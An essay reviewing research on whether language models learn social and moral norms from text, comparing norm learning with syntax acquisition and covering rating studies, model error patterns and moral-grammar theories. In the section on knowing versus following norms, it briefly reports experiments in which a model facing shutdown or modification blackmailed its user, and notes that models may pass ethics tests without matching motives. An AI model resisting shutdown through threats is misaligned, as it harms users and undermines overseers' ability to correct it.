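# Can human norms be learned reliably from text?

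## Norms, text, and the comparison with syntax

A norm is a shared standard of what behaviour is acceptable in a situation. Norms cover grave matters, such as breaking a promise to a dying friend, and small ones, such as humming in a lift. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know from text, including the rules of English grammar, which nobody programmed in. Researchers disagree about whether models can learn norms in the same way. Some think that ordinary writing is full of evidence about what people accept. Others think the evidence is too distorted, or too thin to account for what people know about right and wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that any finite set of examples could settle how a moral word applies to a new case.

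### Moral rules, conventions and everyday norms

Hitting a stranger for fun is wrong, and most people would say it stays wrong where the law allows it, which marks the rule against it as moral. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a convention, because only an agreement makes driving on the left correct in Japan and dangerous in France. Many rules are partly moral and partly conventional. Spitting at someone's feet is an insult only by convention, but once the convention exists, the insult is a moral matter.

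Whether a norm is a convention or a moral rule affects how hard it is to learn. A learner cannot deduce from other facts which side of the road the French drive on, so learning a convention requires separate evidence for each place. A moral rule may follow from a more general idea, such as a concern about harm, and a learner who has grasped that idea would then need fewer examples.

Everyday norms are unwritten rules about ordinary conduct. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, give laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and reading in church as examples of such conduct. They crossed 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, and used ratings from 555 Americans, who scored scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings,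 and their average is its consensus rating, such as 7.89 for reading in class and 4.57 for kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues assume that each person's rating is an estimate of a shared standard more than a statement of taste. Someone who marks down kissing at the movies may simply dislike it, but without some such assumption the average would not measure a norm.

What people approve of also differs from what they do. Many drivers break the speed limit and would still say that one shouldn't. Most people probably don't wave to a friend in their own room every day, yet doing so got a consensus rating of 7.72. Text mixes evidence about behaviour, such as reports of acts, with evidence about norms, such as reports of the frowns, apologies or complaints that follow them.

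### How a model learns from text

Distributional learning means learning what words and situations mean from the contexts they appear in across text. If "library" often occurs near "whispered", and "shouted" in a library scene is often closely followed by "glared", a learner that tracks these patterns has some information about noise in libraries, even if no sentence states the rule. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked how much information the distribution of English words holds about English constructions, which are pairings of a form with a meaning. They used the language model RoBERTa as a stand-in for that distribution. They found that many constructions showed up as patterns of statistical affinity between words, including some that look alike but differ in meaning, though they also saw signs that affinity alone may not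 be enough to identify every construction.

A language model does its distributional learning in pretraining. Developers assemble a body of text, called a corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to make the token that did come next more probable, and repeats this trillions of times for the largest models. Nobody labels the text as grammatical, polite or wrong, so the model learns grammar or manners only insofar as they help it predict text.

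In post-training, developers substantially change the pretrained model using instructions, examples of good answers and feedback on the answers it gives. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary in a debate among linguists, describes models fresh from pretraining as "lousy conversationalists" and says that the public ignored GPT-3 but was "blown away" by ChatGPT, its post-trained version. It adds that researchers can detect grammatical knowledge in the probabilities of a model that has only been pretrained, even though such a model appears unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

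The people who write example answers and grade the model's replies teach it some norms directly. When a finished chatbot gives a sensible verdict on laughing at a funeral, both the corpus and this training may have contributed, and testing the chatbot alone cannot show how much each did.

### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

Syntax, the set of rules by which words combine into sentences, is the natural comparison for norms. Speakers learn its rules largely without lessons, follow them without being able to state most of them, and apply them to sentences nobody has uttered before. Roughly the same is true of everyday norms. Syntax is also a useful comparison because linguists have argued about its learnability for sixty years and have developed precise tests.

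The usual test is a minimal pair: two sentences, or two cases, alike except for the one feature under test. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model that predicts each word from those before it also assigns a probability to a whole sentence s of n words:

log p(s) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

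The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, which a program generated from templates that linguists wrote. Twenty people judged a sample of the pairs. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time.

The pairing is essential because probability and grammaticality are different. An ungrammatical remark about the weather may be far more probable than a grammatical one about Byzantine tax law. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out the implications and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The difference in probability between two sentences is informative about grammar when they mean nearly the same thing, but the probabilities of unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical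 sentences overlap heavily. Critics reply that using pairs makes the test too easy for models, since people can judge a sentence on its own.

Norms are harder to test this way. "He laughed at the party" and "He laughed at the funeral" differ by one word, but that word changes the topic, the mood and much else that affects probability. A lower score for the funeral sentence might reflect only that people rarely laugh at funerals.

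### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument that text or speech alone cannot teach grammar is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that learners know more than their evidence could have taught them, so some of the knowledge must be built in. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set it out in five steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A learner has to find the right generalisation in a set of candidates. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and fails to rule out most of the candidates. Children find the right one anyway. It is not obvious how any general-purpose learning procedure could do that. Therefore children must have biases specific to language that lead them to it. Some writers have applied the argument to morality.

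English questions are the classic case. A child who hears "The man will leave" and "Will the man leave?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules agree on simple sentences but give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave", where the first rule yields the nonsensical "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Sentences that would show which rule is right are rare. They made up under 0.1% of speech to children by an earlier count, and about 0.2% of the sentences in the corpus that Yang and colleagues built. Children still settle on the second, structural rule. In one study from the 1980s, they scored 38% before the age of about four years and seven months, and 80% in the year or so after it.

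Language models look like a counterexample, since nobody gave them a grammar, but they read far more than a child hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* puts a child's intake at 2 to 7 million words a year, compared with tens of trillions of tokens for recent large models. These models therefore take in at least hundreds of thousands of times as much language as a child hears by the age of five.

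Researchers have trained small models on 10 to 100 million words, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best of these models scored 81% on BLiMP after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, which is close to the score for individual humans. The comparison still somewhat favours the models, because most of them go through their corpus three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Organisers of a competition for such models have replied that people can revisit what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification given for this reply.

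BLiMP mostly tests core grammar, however, and the poverty argument rests on rarer phenomena. Yang and colleagues trained models on text resembling a child's input after deleting the direct examples of four such phenomena that their filters could detect. With 10 million words, a Transformer (the design behind current language models) scored above the 50% chance level on all four:

| Phenomenon | Transformer | Five-word counting model |
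|---|---|---|
| Where a question word may come from ("islands") | 68.2% | 58.3% |
| When "want to" may shrink to "wanna" | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| Forming yes/no questions | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| What "herself" may refer to | 52.8% | 45.3% |

Yang and colleagues read this as a challenge to the claim that innate syntax is the only route to such knowledge. The right-hand column, which shows the results of a crude model that only counts sequences of up to five words, is a reason for caution. That model did as well as the Transformer or better on "wanna" and on questions, so beating chance on those two phenomena is poor evidence that the Transformer had found a structural rule. The result for islands is better evidence. More text did not fix question formation, which stayed at 53.8% with 50 million words, and putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference.

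Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models have neither refuted nor vindicated the poverty argument. That seems right about children, but it leaves open the separate claim that a system learning only from strings of words can never become linguistically competent. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this claim the "String Statistics Strawman", and here the evidence favours them, since GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, scored above 90% on every part of Yang and colleagues' test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a subtler worry, that a model might give the same answers as people while following different rules.

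The objection that models need far more text than children is much weaker for norms, because nobody requires a model to learn manners from as few words as a child hears. The objection still has some force for rare situations, which may appear only a few times in even the largest corpus. The worry that a model has learned different rules from people also applies to these situations, since two rules that agree on every familiar case can still disagree on an unfamiliar one.

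### Learning the rare from the common

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and an adjective normally comes after the number. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found only 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about one utterance in five thousand. They trained small models on that corpus and tested them on 2,027 new phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable. For each phrase, the model had to score the correct version above four damaged ones, one with the adjective and number swapped and three that each lacked the article, the adjective or the number. The score corrected for length and word frequency. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

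The models got about 70% right. When Misra and Mahowald deleted all 2,448 detected examples and trained again, accuracy fell only to 47%. As a check, they trained another model on a corpus in which a scrambled order, as in "ninety whopping a pages", replaced every genuine example. That model learned the scrambled order from over two thousand examples less well, scoring 37%, than the earlier model had learned the genuine order with no detected examples.

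The evidence for the construction had to come from elsewhere in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald tested several possible sources by deleting them too. Phrases such as "a few days" put "a" before a plural, and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural measure as a single unit. Deleting these made the unseen construction much less probable, while deleting a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect. Part of the evidence was a shallower pattern in word frequency. In the corpus, "a" precedes an adjective about fifteen times as often as it precedes a number, and evening out that imbalance also weakened learning of the construction. When Misra and Mahowald left direct examples in, the construction was learned better from examples with varied adjectives and nouns than from a similar number of repetitive ones.

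In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended this finding to fifteen grammatical phenomena, using models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they estimated which sentences had most influenced the model, set aside those that contained the phenomenon itself, and retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. In all fifteen cases, accuracy fell further than it did after removing matched random sentences, by a median of 12 percentage points. The influential sentences tended to share structure with the phenomenon. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a harder sentence in which a relative clause separates "themselves" from the noun it refers to.

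Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite contrary evidence from a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted invented words in the training text. Models learned how such a word behaves from direct examples, such as "X loves herself", but failed when the evidence was less direct, as in "X helping the child loves herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the deletion experiments show real generalisation or only leftover word associations that keep accuracy somewhat above chance. The counting models in Misra and Mahowald's study scored 0%, which is evidence against the simplest version of the word-association explanation, but other versions remain possible.

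Meaning has proved harder to learn from text than form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on "let alone", which occurs fewer than 300 times in a corpus of 100 million words. The models learned the restrictions on its form with 88% to 99% accuracy, where chance was 25%, but scored about 5% on its meaning. Given "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", they showed no sign of recognizing which pair costs more. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on more natural sentences. Every model trained on a human-sized corpus again failed on meaning, while some models with at least 400 million parameters, trained on far more text, passed 90%. The model studied most closely learned form early in training and meaning much later, at roughly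 the same time as it learned physical relations between things.

Learning norms is surely more like learning "let alone" than like learning subject-verb agreement. Whether someone may laugh at a funeral depends on what a funeral is, who has died and who is listening, and has little to do with word order. Models' success with agreement is therefore weak evidence that they can learn norms from text. Their success with "let alone" is somewhat better evidence, though it took larger models.

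### What reliable learning would require

The grammatical cases suggest three requirements for saying that a model has learned norms reliably from text. First, the text must contain enough signal, meaning that people's approval and disapproval leave traces a learner can tell apart from everything else that shapes writing. There is no fixed threshold for this, since 2,448 examples were plenty for learning one construction, but only half of another was learned from a few hundred.

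The amount depends on whether norms have a structure that lets a model learn about one from examples of another. "A few days" helped with "a beautiful five days" because both treat several things as a unit. Similarly, if norms have such a structure, evidence about phones in cinemas would help with phones at a poetry reading, because both involve an audience that wants quiet. If norms were a list of unrelated items, each would need its own evidence, and a model would know only those that people happen to write about.

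Finally, a model must judge correctly in cases the text hardly covers. Average accuracy can hide failures in these cases, as small models' good BLiMP scores hid their trouble with questions. A model that is right about laughing at job interviews but wrong about a new and serious situation has not learned norms reliably in the sense that matters most to its users.

The comparison with syntax may also make norms look easier to learn than they are. Almost every published sentence follows the rule about "annoy" and "annoys", whereas people often break norms and write about it when they do. Native speakers rarely disagree about whether "The cats annoys Tim" is grammatical, but they do disagree about tipping, eating meat and when a lie is kind. Every grammatical sentence is also an example of the rules it follows, while people may never write down a norm that everyone takes for granted.

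## The view that text teaches norms well

People write a great deal about broken norms. They complain about neighbours, ask strangers online whether they behaved badly, and tell stories in which a guest says the wrong thing and the table goes quiet. They also write about good conduct, as when they praise a colleague's tact. Those who think that text teaches norms well argue that a large corpus therefore contains millions of reports of approval and disapproval, and that a system that has to predict the next word will do it better if it has learned what people approve of.

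### Why writing should carry norms

One definition of norms ties them closely to words. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Sanctions include prison, smiles, frowns and gossip. On this account, a behaviour is normative when people conventionally encourage it, or discourage its opposite, even among strangers. Many sanctions consist of words, and writers often describe the rest.

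People often write about breaking norms, but their accounts can still be evidence for those norms if they mention how others reacted. For example, a report of someone shouting in a library is evidence of a norm against shouting if it mentions that someone glared. It may even be better evidence than a report of people reading quietly, since they might do that without any rule because they like quiet.

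Leon Li and Michael Tomasello argue that language also helps people initiate, maintain, revise and coordinate moral norms (cited in Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*). If so, a corpus contains part of that process, such as the arguments in which people settle whether phones are acceptable at dinner.

Text may teach something even about norms that people follow and enforce without being able to state them precisely. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms and distinguish them from explicit norms, which people can state as rules. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. A novelist can write that a man stood too close and that the woman he was talking to stepped back. From enough sentences like that, a learner that has only text could work out that people should stand farther from strangers than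 from friends, though probably not exactly how far.

Leibo and colleagues also give an example of how much models have already learned. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside phones. They assumed that designers would have to write down the robot's goal, and nobody knew how to specify all the common sense needed to follow an instruction like "clean the room". Current language models treat a phone as more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, although nobody taught them this item by item.

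### People as pattern completers

Some of the same researchers make the bolder claim that people themselves follow norms by doing roughly what a language model does. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call this predictive pattern completion in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their account, a person's brain represents the current situation along with relevant memories, and continues the pattern much as a language model continues a text. The person in effect answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and acts on the answer.

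Leibo and colleagues contrast this with rational-choice theories, in which a person lists the options, works out the consequences of each, and picks the one with the highest expected value. Those theories need someone to specify in advance what the person wants. In the pattern-completion theory, tastes come from experience and culture, like everything else in the pattern. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but they hold that pattern completion can explain those effects too, with fewer assumptions.

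The theory aims to explain five facts about norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and sanctions maintain them. It needs almost no extra assumptions to explain context-dependence, because the situation and the person's role in it are part of the pattern to complete. A joke that is fine about one's own family can be offensive about a friend's. Leibo and colleagues explain automatic behaviour by proposing that people absorb implicit norms into long-term memory through experience, but follow explicit norms by deliberately attending to a rule. A guest who sees a sign asking visitors to remove their shoes can follow it at once, and after a year of visits will do it without thinking.

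If this theory is right, a language model is not missing a special moral faculty that people use to follow everyday norms. But the theory is not evidence that text is enough. Leibo and colleagues start with individuals who have already absorbed a culture, and say their approach explains less about how people develop before that point. Children absorb their culture partly from faces, tones of voice and punishment. Researchers have to test whether a system can get the same knowledge from text alone.

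### Predicting 555 average ratings

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, tested chatbots' judgement of social situations, and some scored higher on average than people. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* reports that when the chatbots missed the best answer, they most often chose the second-best, as people did.

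The study by Strimling and colleagues is stronger evidence because it covers far more scenarios, 555 everyday ones, and requires a numerical answer instead of a choice. Its 37 behaviours run from drinking water to fighting, and its 15 situations include an elevator, a family dinner and a football game. Combining every behaviour with every situation produces many cases that people seldom discuss, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle on a date, so a model could not do well just by repeating well-known rules of etiquette.

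Strimling and colleagues first tested GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. They asked it to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario from 0 to 9, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without comment. They also told it how to read ambiguous scenarios. For example, a person who writes on a bus is a passenger writing something during the trip, and is not scrawling on the vehicle. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

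The estimates had an R² of 0.89, meaning that they accounted for 89% of the variation in the consensus ratings. To compare the model with individual people, Strimling and colleagues used the mean absolute error, the average distance between someone's answers and the consensus ratings:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |answer − consensus rating|

Here n is the number of scenarios answered. GPT-4.5's error was 0.68 points, lower than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants were at a disadvantage because they could answer only in whole numbers, so Strimling and colleagues also rounded the model's estimates. The model still beat 553 participants. Each participant rated only 50 scenarios, and some sets may have been harder than others, but comparing the model with each person on the same scenarios gave nearly the same result.

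In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

One objection is that the participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted an average. Strimling and colleagues reply that they assume each rating estimates a shared standard, and they cite psychological research suggesting that people consider others' attitudes when they make such judgements. That is plausible up to a point, but the published figures suggest that the difference in tasks matters a lot. With about 40 ratings per scenario, the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a typical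 rating was about a point and a half from the average. Someone who knew exactly what other Americans think, but disagreed with them, would have been scored as inaccurate.

The comparison with individuals is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but the error of 0.68 is remarkably small even without it. Each average came from only about 40 people, so even a perfect estimate of what Americans in general think would have missed them by about a quarter of a point.

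In a follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. They asked 320 people to estimate the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios, and compared their estimates with those of six language models. The models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if judging the behaviour right or wrong, even though the question was about a population average. This settles the objection fairly well, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating everyone.

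Both studies concern the United States, which English-language text covers unusually well. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested models on 90 societies and found that they do much worse at telling one society's norms from another's.

### Where the models went wrong

Some of the errors in the 2025 study were large. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with each model's error. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less acceptable than people did.

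| Scenario | Consensus rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

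Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture, while three of the models interpreted it as reading privately during the service. If that is right, the models misinterpreted the question but may have learned the norm correctly. Asking separately about reading a hymn and reading a thriller would test this. The same problem may affect "reading in class", which could mean reading the set text or ignoring the teacher. Still, recognizing which kind of reading people mean is part of understanding everyday norms, and the models were worse at it than ordinary Americans.

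The models made a different sort of error about mumbling at the movies. Strimling and colleagues point out that "mumbling" usually sounds bad, but that in a cinema it is the least disruptive way to say something to a friend. All four models seem to have judged mumbling by the word's usual negative tone and missed this exception. This is a more serious problem for the view that text teaches norms, because a model learns the word mostly from contexts other than cinemas. But this is only one scenario, and people also rated mumbling slightly below the middle of the scale.

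Strimling and colleagues attribute the error about kissing at the movies to the training text. Films and novels contain many romantic scenes in cinemas but little about the people sitting behind the couple. A model that learned accurately from them would still get the norm wrong.

The models also tended to make the same errors. Strimling and colleagues took each model's error on every scenario, keeping the plus or minus sign, and correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small part of this correlation comes from chance differences in who rated each scenario. If the 40 raters happened to be unusually strict, every model would appear too lenient. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this effect would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the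 correlation comes from errors the models share.

Strimling and colleagues think the shared errors may mark the limits of what anyone can learn from patterns in text. The models could also share errors because companies train them on overlapping corpora and post-train them in similar ways, or because an ambiguous scenario misled all of them. The newer models did well on waving in one's own room, where GPT-4.5 had made its largest error, so at least some errors are not permanent.

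Shared errors also limit how much one can gain by averaging several models. Suppose that k estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging more estimates reduces their independent errors but not the error they share. In the 2025 study, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.5, so averaging even a very large number of such models would leave about half the variance, and a typical error about 70% as large as a single model's. If people's errors were completely independent, averaging 40 people's estimates would cut the typical error to about 16% of one person's.

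The follow-up fits this pattern. Combining models helped little, while combining people's estimates helped a lot because individuals made different mistakes. Combinations of people and models did substantially better than either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), a study of bias in mixed groups of people and models, also reports that models are individually accurate but too alike, and that adding people improves the result.

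The success of the mixed groups is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that text teaches norms. If the models had learned everything about these averages, adding less accurate human guesses would not have helped, so people must have contributed something the models lacked. Some of it may be knowledge from sitting in cinemas and churches that people seldom write down. Some of it may only be that the guessers and the original raters understood the scenarios in the same way.

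### High correlation and real agreement

A high correlation shows that a model's ratings rise and fall with people's ratings, but not that the two sets of ratings are close. Suppose people rate three acts 3, 4.5 and 6, and a model rates them 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. The correlation is perfect, yet the model's rating is 1.5 points too low for the first act and 1.5 points too high for the last.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared the predictions of two OpenAI models with 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

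The objection is right about correlation and applies to the R² of 0.89, but it applies much less to the mean absolute error, which would have been a full point in the example of the three acts. In the 2025 study's actual results, GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89) but also a larger error, so it was apparently better at ranking the scenarios and worse at placing them on the scale.

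How much this exaggeration matters depends on how the model is used. An assistant can choose the more polite of two replies by ranking them, but to decide whether something is acceptable at all, it needs to know where the line falls. A model that exaggerates could get the ranking right and still rate as unacceptable things that most people tolerate. Grizzard's team used text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, which are older than the models Strimling and colleagues used. The extreme guesses in the follow-up also suggest that people commonly exaggerate when they estimate averages.

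Agreement may also depend on the wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. One possible reason is that the models had met the original scenarios, or discussions of them, in their training data. This is less likely to be a problem for the 555 scenarios, since most are combinations that few people would have written about. But their design extends one that psychologists published in 1974, so some overlap with the training data is likely.

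A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts and reasons that people and models gave in 500 moral cases. Several models usually agreed with the majority of people, but they more often cited harm, respect, safety, justice or wrongness in general, while people more often cited keeping a promise, trust, kindness or the details of the situation. A model that objects to a broken promise only because somebody was hurt might approve of breaking one when nobody would find out.

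The models' explanations are weaker evidence than their verdicts, because the reasons someone gives for a judgement may not be the reasons they made it. Leibo and colleagues note that people often struggle to explain their judgements even though they enforce norms quite consistently. The emphasis on safety and respect in the models' explanations may also come from post-training, in which developers focus closely on those topics.

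### What pretraining contributes

Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this accuracy, but all the models they tested had been through post-training, which may account for some of it. Developers probably didn't give much feedback about playing cards in church, but they may well have taught the models to answer survey questions sensibly, and perhaps to be cautious about rude behaviour.

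Yu and colleagues looked for moral structure in base models, which have only been pretrained. They used a version of psychology's moral foundations theory that divides moral concerns into five partly separate kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with the post-trained version of each.

For each foundation they collected about 200 short scenarios, plus a comparison set in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. They gave the scenarios to a model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting one average from another gave a direction for each foundation:

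v(care) = average activations for care scenarios − average activations for comparison scenarios

They then measured how far the activations for each of a set of Reddit posts pointed along v. People had labelled these posts by foundation, and none of the posts had been used to find the directions. If a model represents care as a distinct concern, posts about care should score higher on the care direction than other posts.

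Yu and colleagues found some separation for every foundation in every base model, 35 combinations in all, but the effect was often small. The gap between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also reported each result for whichever layer of the model gave the clearest separation, which makes the effect look somewhat stronger.

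The effect of post-training on this structure varied by model. It strengthened the separation for care in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity in the Mistral model, but weakened it for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. If the structure came from feedback, one would not expect it to exist beforehand, or expect feedback to weaken it so broadly.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They added a multiple of v to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

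new activations = old activations + α × v

A larger α should make the model endorse that foundation more strongly, and a negative α should make it endorse it less. This worked in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, with answers shifting roughly in proportion to α. The model therefore uses these directions when it answers, and they are more than a by-product of moral vocabulary.

This is good evidence that pretraining on text produces some moral structure, but it doesn't show that pretraining produces accurate knowledge of norms. Recognizing that a post concerns loyalty is different from knowing whether people would approve of what its author did. A more direct test would give the 555 scenarios to a base model and read its estimates from the probabilities it assigns to each possible rating. If a base model did nearly as well as its post-trained version, this objection would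 be very weak.

### Knowing a norm and following it

The mathematician Olle Häggström praised the 2025 study but warned against reading too much into it. In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), he objected to an earlier blog post in which he thought three of the study's authors had blurred the difference between knowing social norms and being inclined to follow them. People often break norms they know, and he argued that models do too, citing experiments in which a model facing shutdown or modification blackmailed its user. He had little doubt that such a model is aware that blackmail violates social norms.

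Häggström quoted a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Candidates for office in imperial China had to write essays on Confucian ethics, and the government promoted those who wrote convincing ones. The examination selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, and Yudkowsky said it did not reliably produce ethical officials. He expects developers will one day boast about models that give the right answers on ethics tests, and that those answers will be weak evidence of the models' motives.

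This is an important objection to taking the 555 scenarios as evidence that a model is safe, but it does not count against the claim that text teaches norms. Yudkowsky's argument partly depends on that claim, because a candidate has to know what the examiners want to hear before saying it.

The theory of pattern completion suggests why a language model might learn a norm without following it. A person completes the pattern for someone like themselves in their situation, whereas a model that has only had pretraining can continue the pattern for anyone who appears in its corpus. To continue a story about a thief well, it has to predict both the theft and how the neighbours react when they find out. Leibo and colleagues write that when current models misbehave, they often seem to have forgotten which part they were meant to play. If that is right, a model can learn from text what most people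 would think of an act, but whether it behaves accordingly depends on the part that post-training and the prompt have given it.

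## The view that morality has a grammar the evidence is too thin to teach

Predicting how Americans will rate shouting in a library requires knowledge of libraries and Americans, but people also have more abstract moral knowledge. Most accept that someone may redirect a danger so that it kills one person instead of five, but not that someone may stop the danger by using a person as an obstacle. Few remember anyone teaching them the difference. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a child's experience contains too little evidence to teach it. They conclude that the human mind starts out with a moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles comparable to those of syntax.

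### Rawls's comparison

The philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice with grammatical competence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Linguists look for principles that would reproduce native speakers' judgements about sentences, and Rawls thought moral philosophers could study people's considered judgements in a similar way. He never worked out the comparison in detail, but the legal scholar John Mikhail did. Phelan's review of Mikhail's 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition* describes how Mikhail found moral counterparts for the main parts of Noam Chomsky's theory of language.

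In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, an early outline of this programme, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke adapted three of Chomsky's questions to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. Part of their answer was that people have a mental system of rules that determines what is required, permitted or forbidden.

Others developed the comparison with grammar. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that ordinary people have never heard of the principles that seem to explain their moral judgments, and that it is unclear how they could have worked out these principles from the examples they meet. The philosopher Susan Dwyer made a similar argument about the early age at which children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The biologist Marc Hauser borrowed Chomsky's idea of parameters, a few open settings in an otherwise innate grammar. A child who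 hears English sets one of them so that prepositions come before nouns. Hauser proposed that a culture sets moral parameters, including whom it is permissible to kill, in much the same way.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of the whole approach, gives "don't harm x, unless P" in *Is Morality Innate?* as an example of what an innate rule with open settings might look like. A culture would decide who counts as x (family, neighbours, everyone) and what counts as P (revenge, sport, initiation). Prinz objects that if cultures can add exceptions freely, the rule only means that people should avoid harm except when they needn't. To be informative, the theory has to limit the possible settings, as Chomsky's does. *Moral Nativism* (2017), a review of this research, found little evidence that moral judgement works by principles and parameters. But because people learn moral rules easily, it concluded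 that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

### Mikhail's two arguments

Mikhail calls his first argument the argument for moral grammar. People can judge an endless variety of acts, including ones they have never come across. They cannot have memorised a verdict for each, so they must have a finite set of rules for working one out from the features of a case.

This argument does not show that the rules are innate, since people could have learned them. It may not even show that people use rules in Mikhail's sense, because someone who compares each new case with remembered ones can also judge any number of cases. But resemblance is a poor predictor of how people judge some pairs of cases, and Mikhail relies heavily on such pairs.

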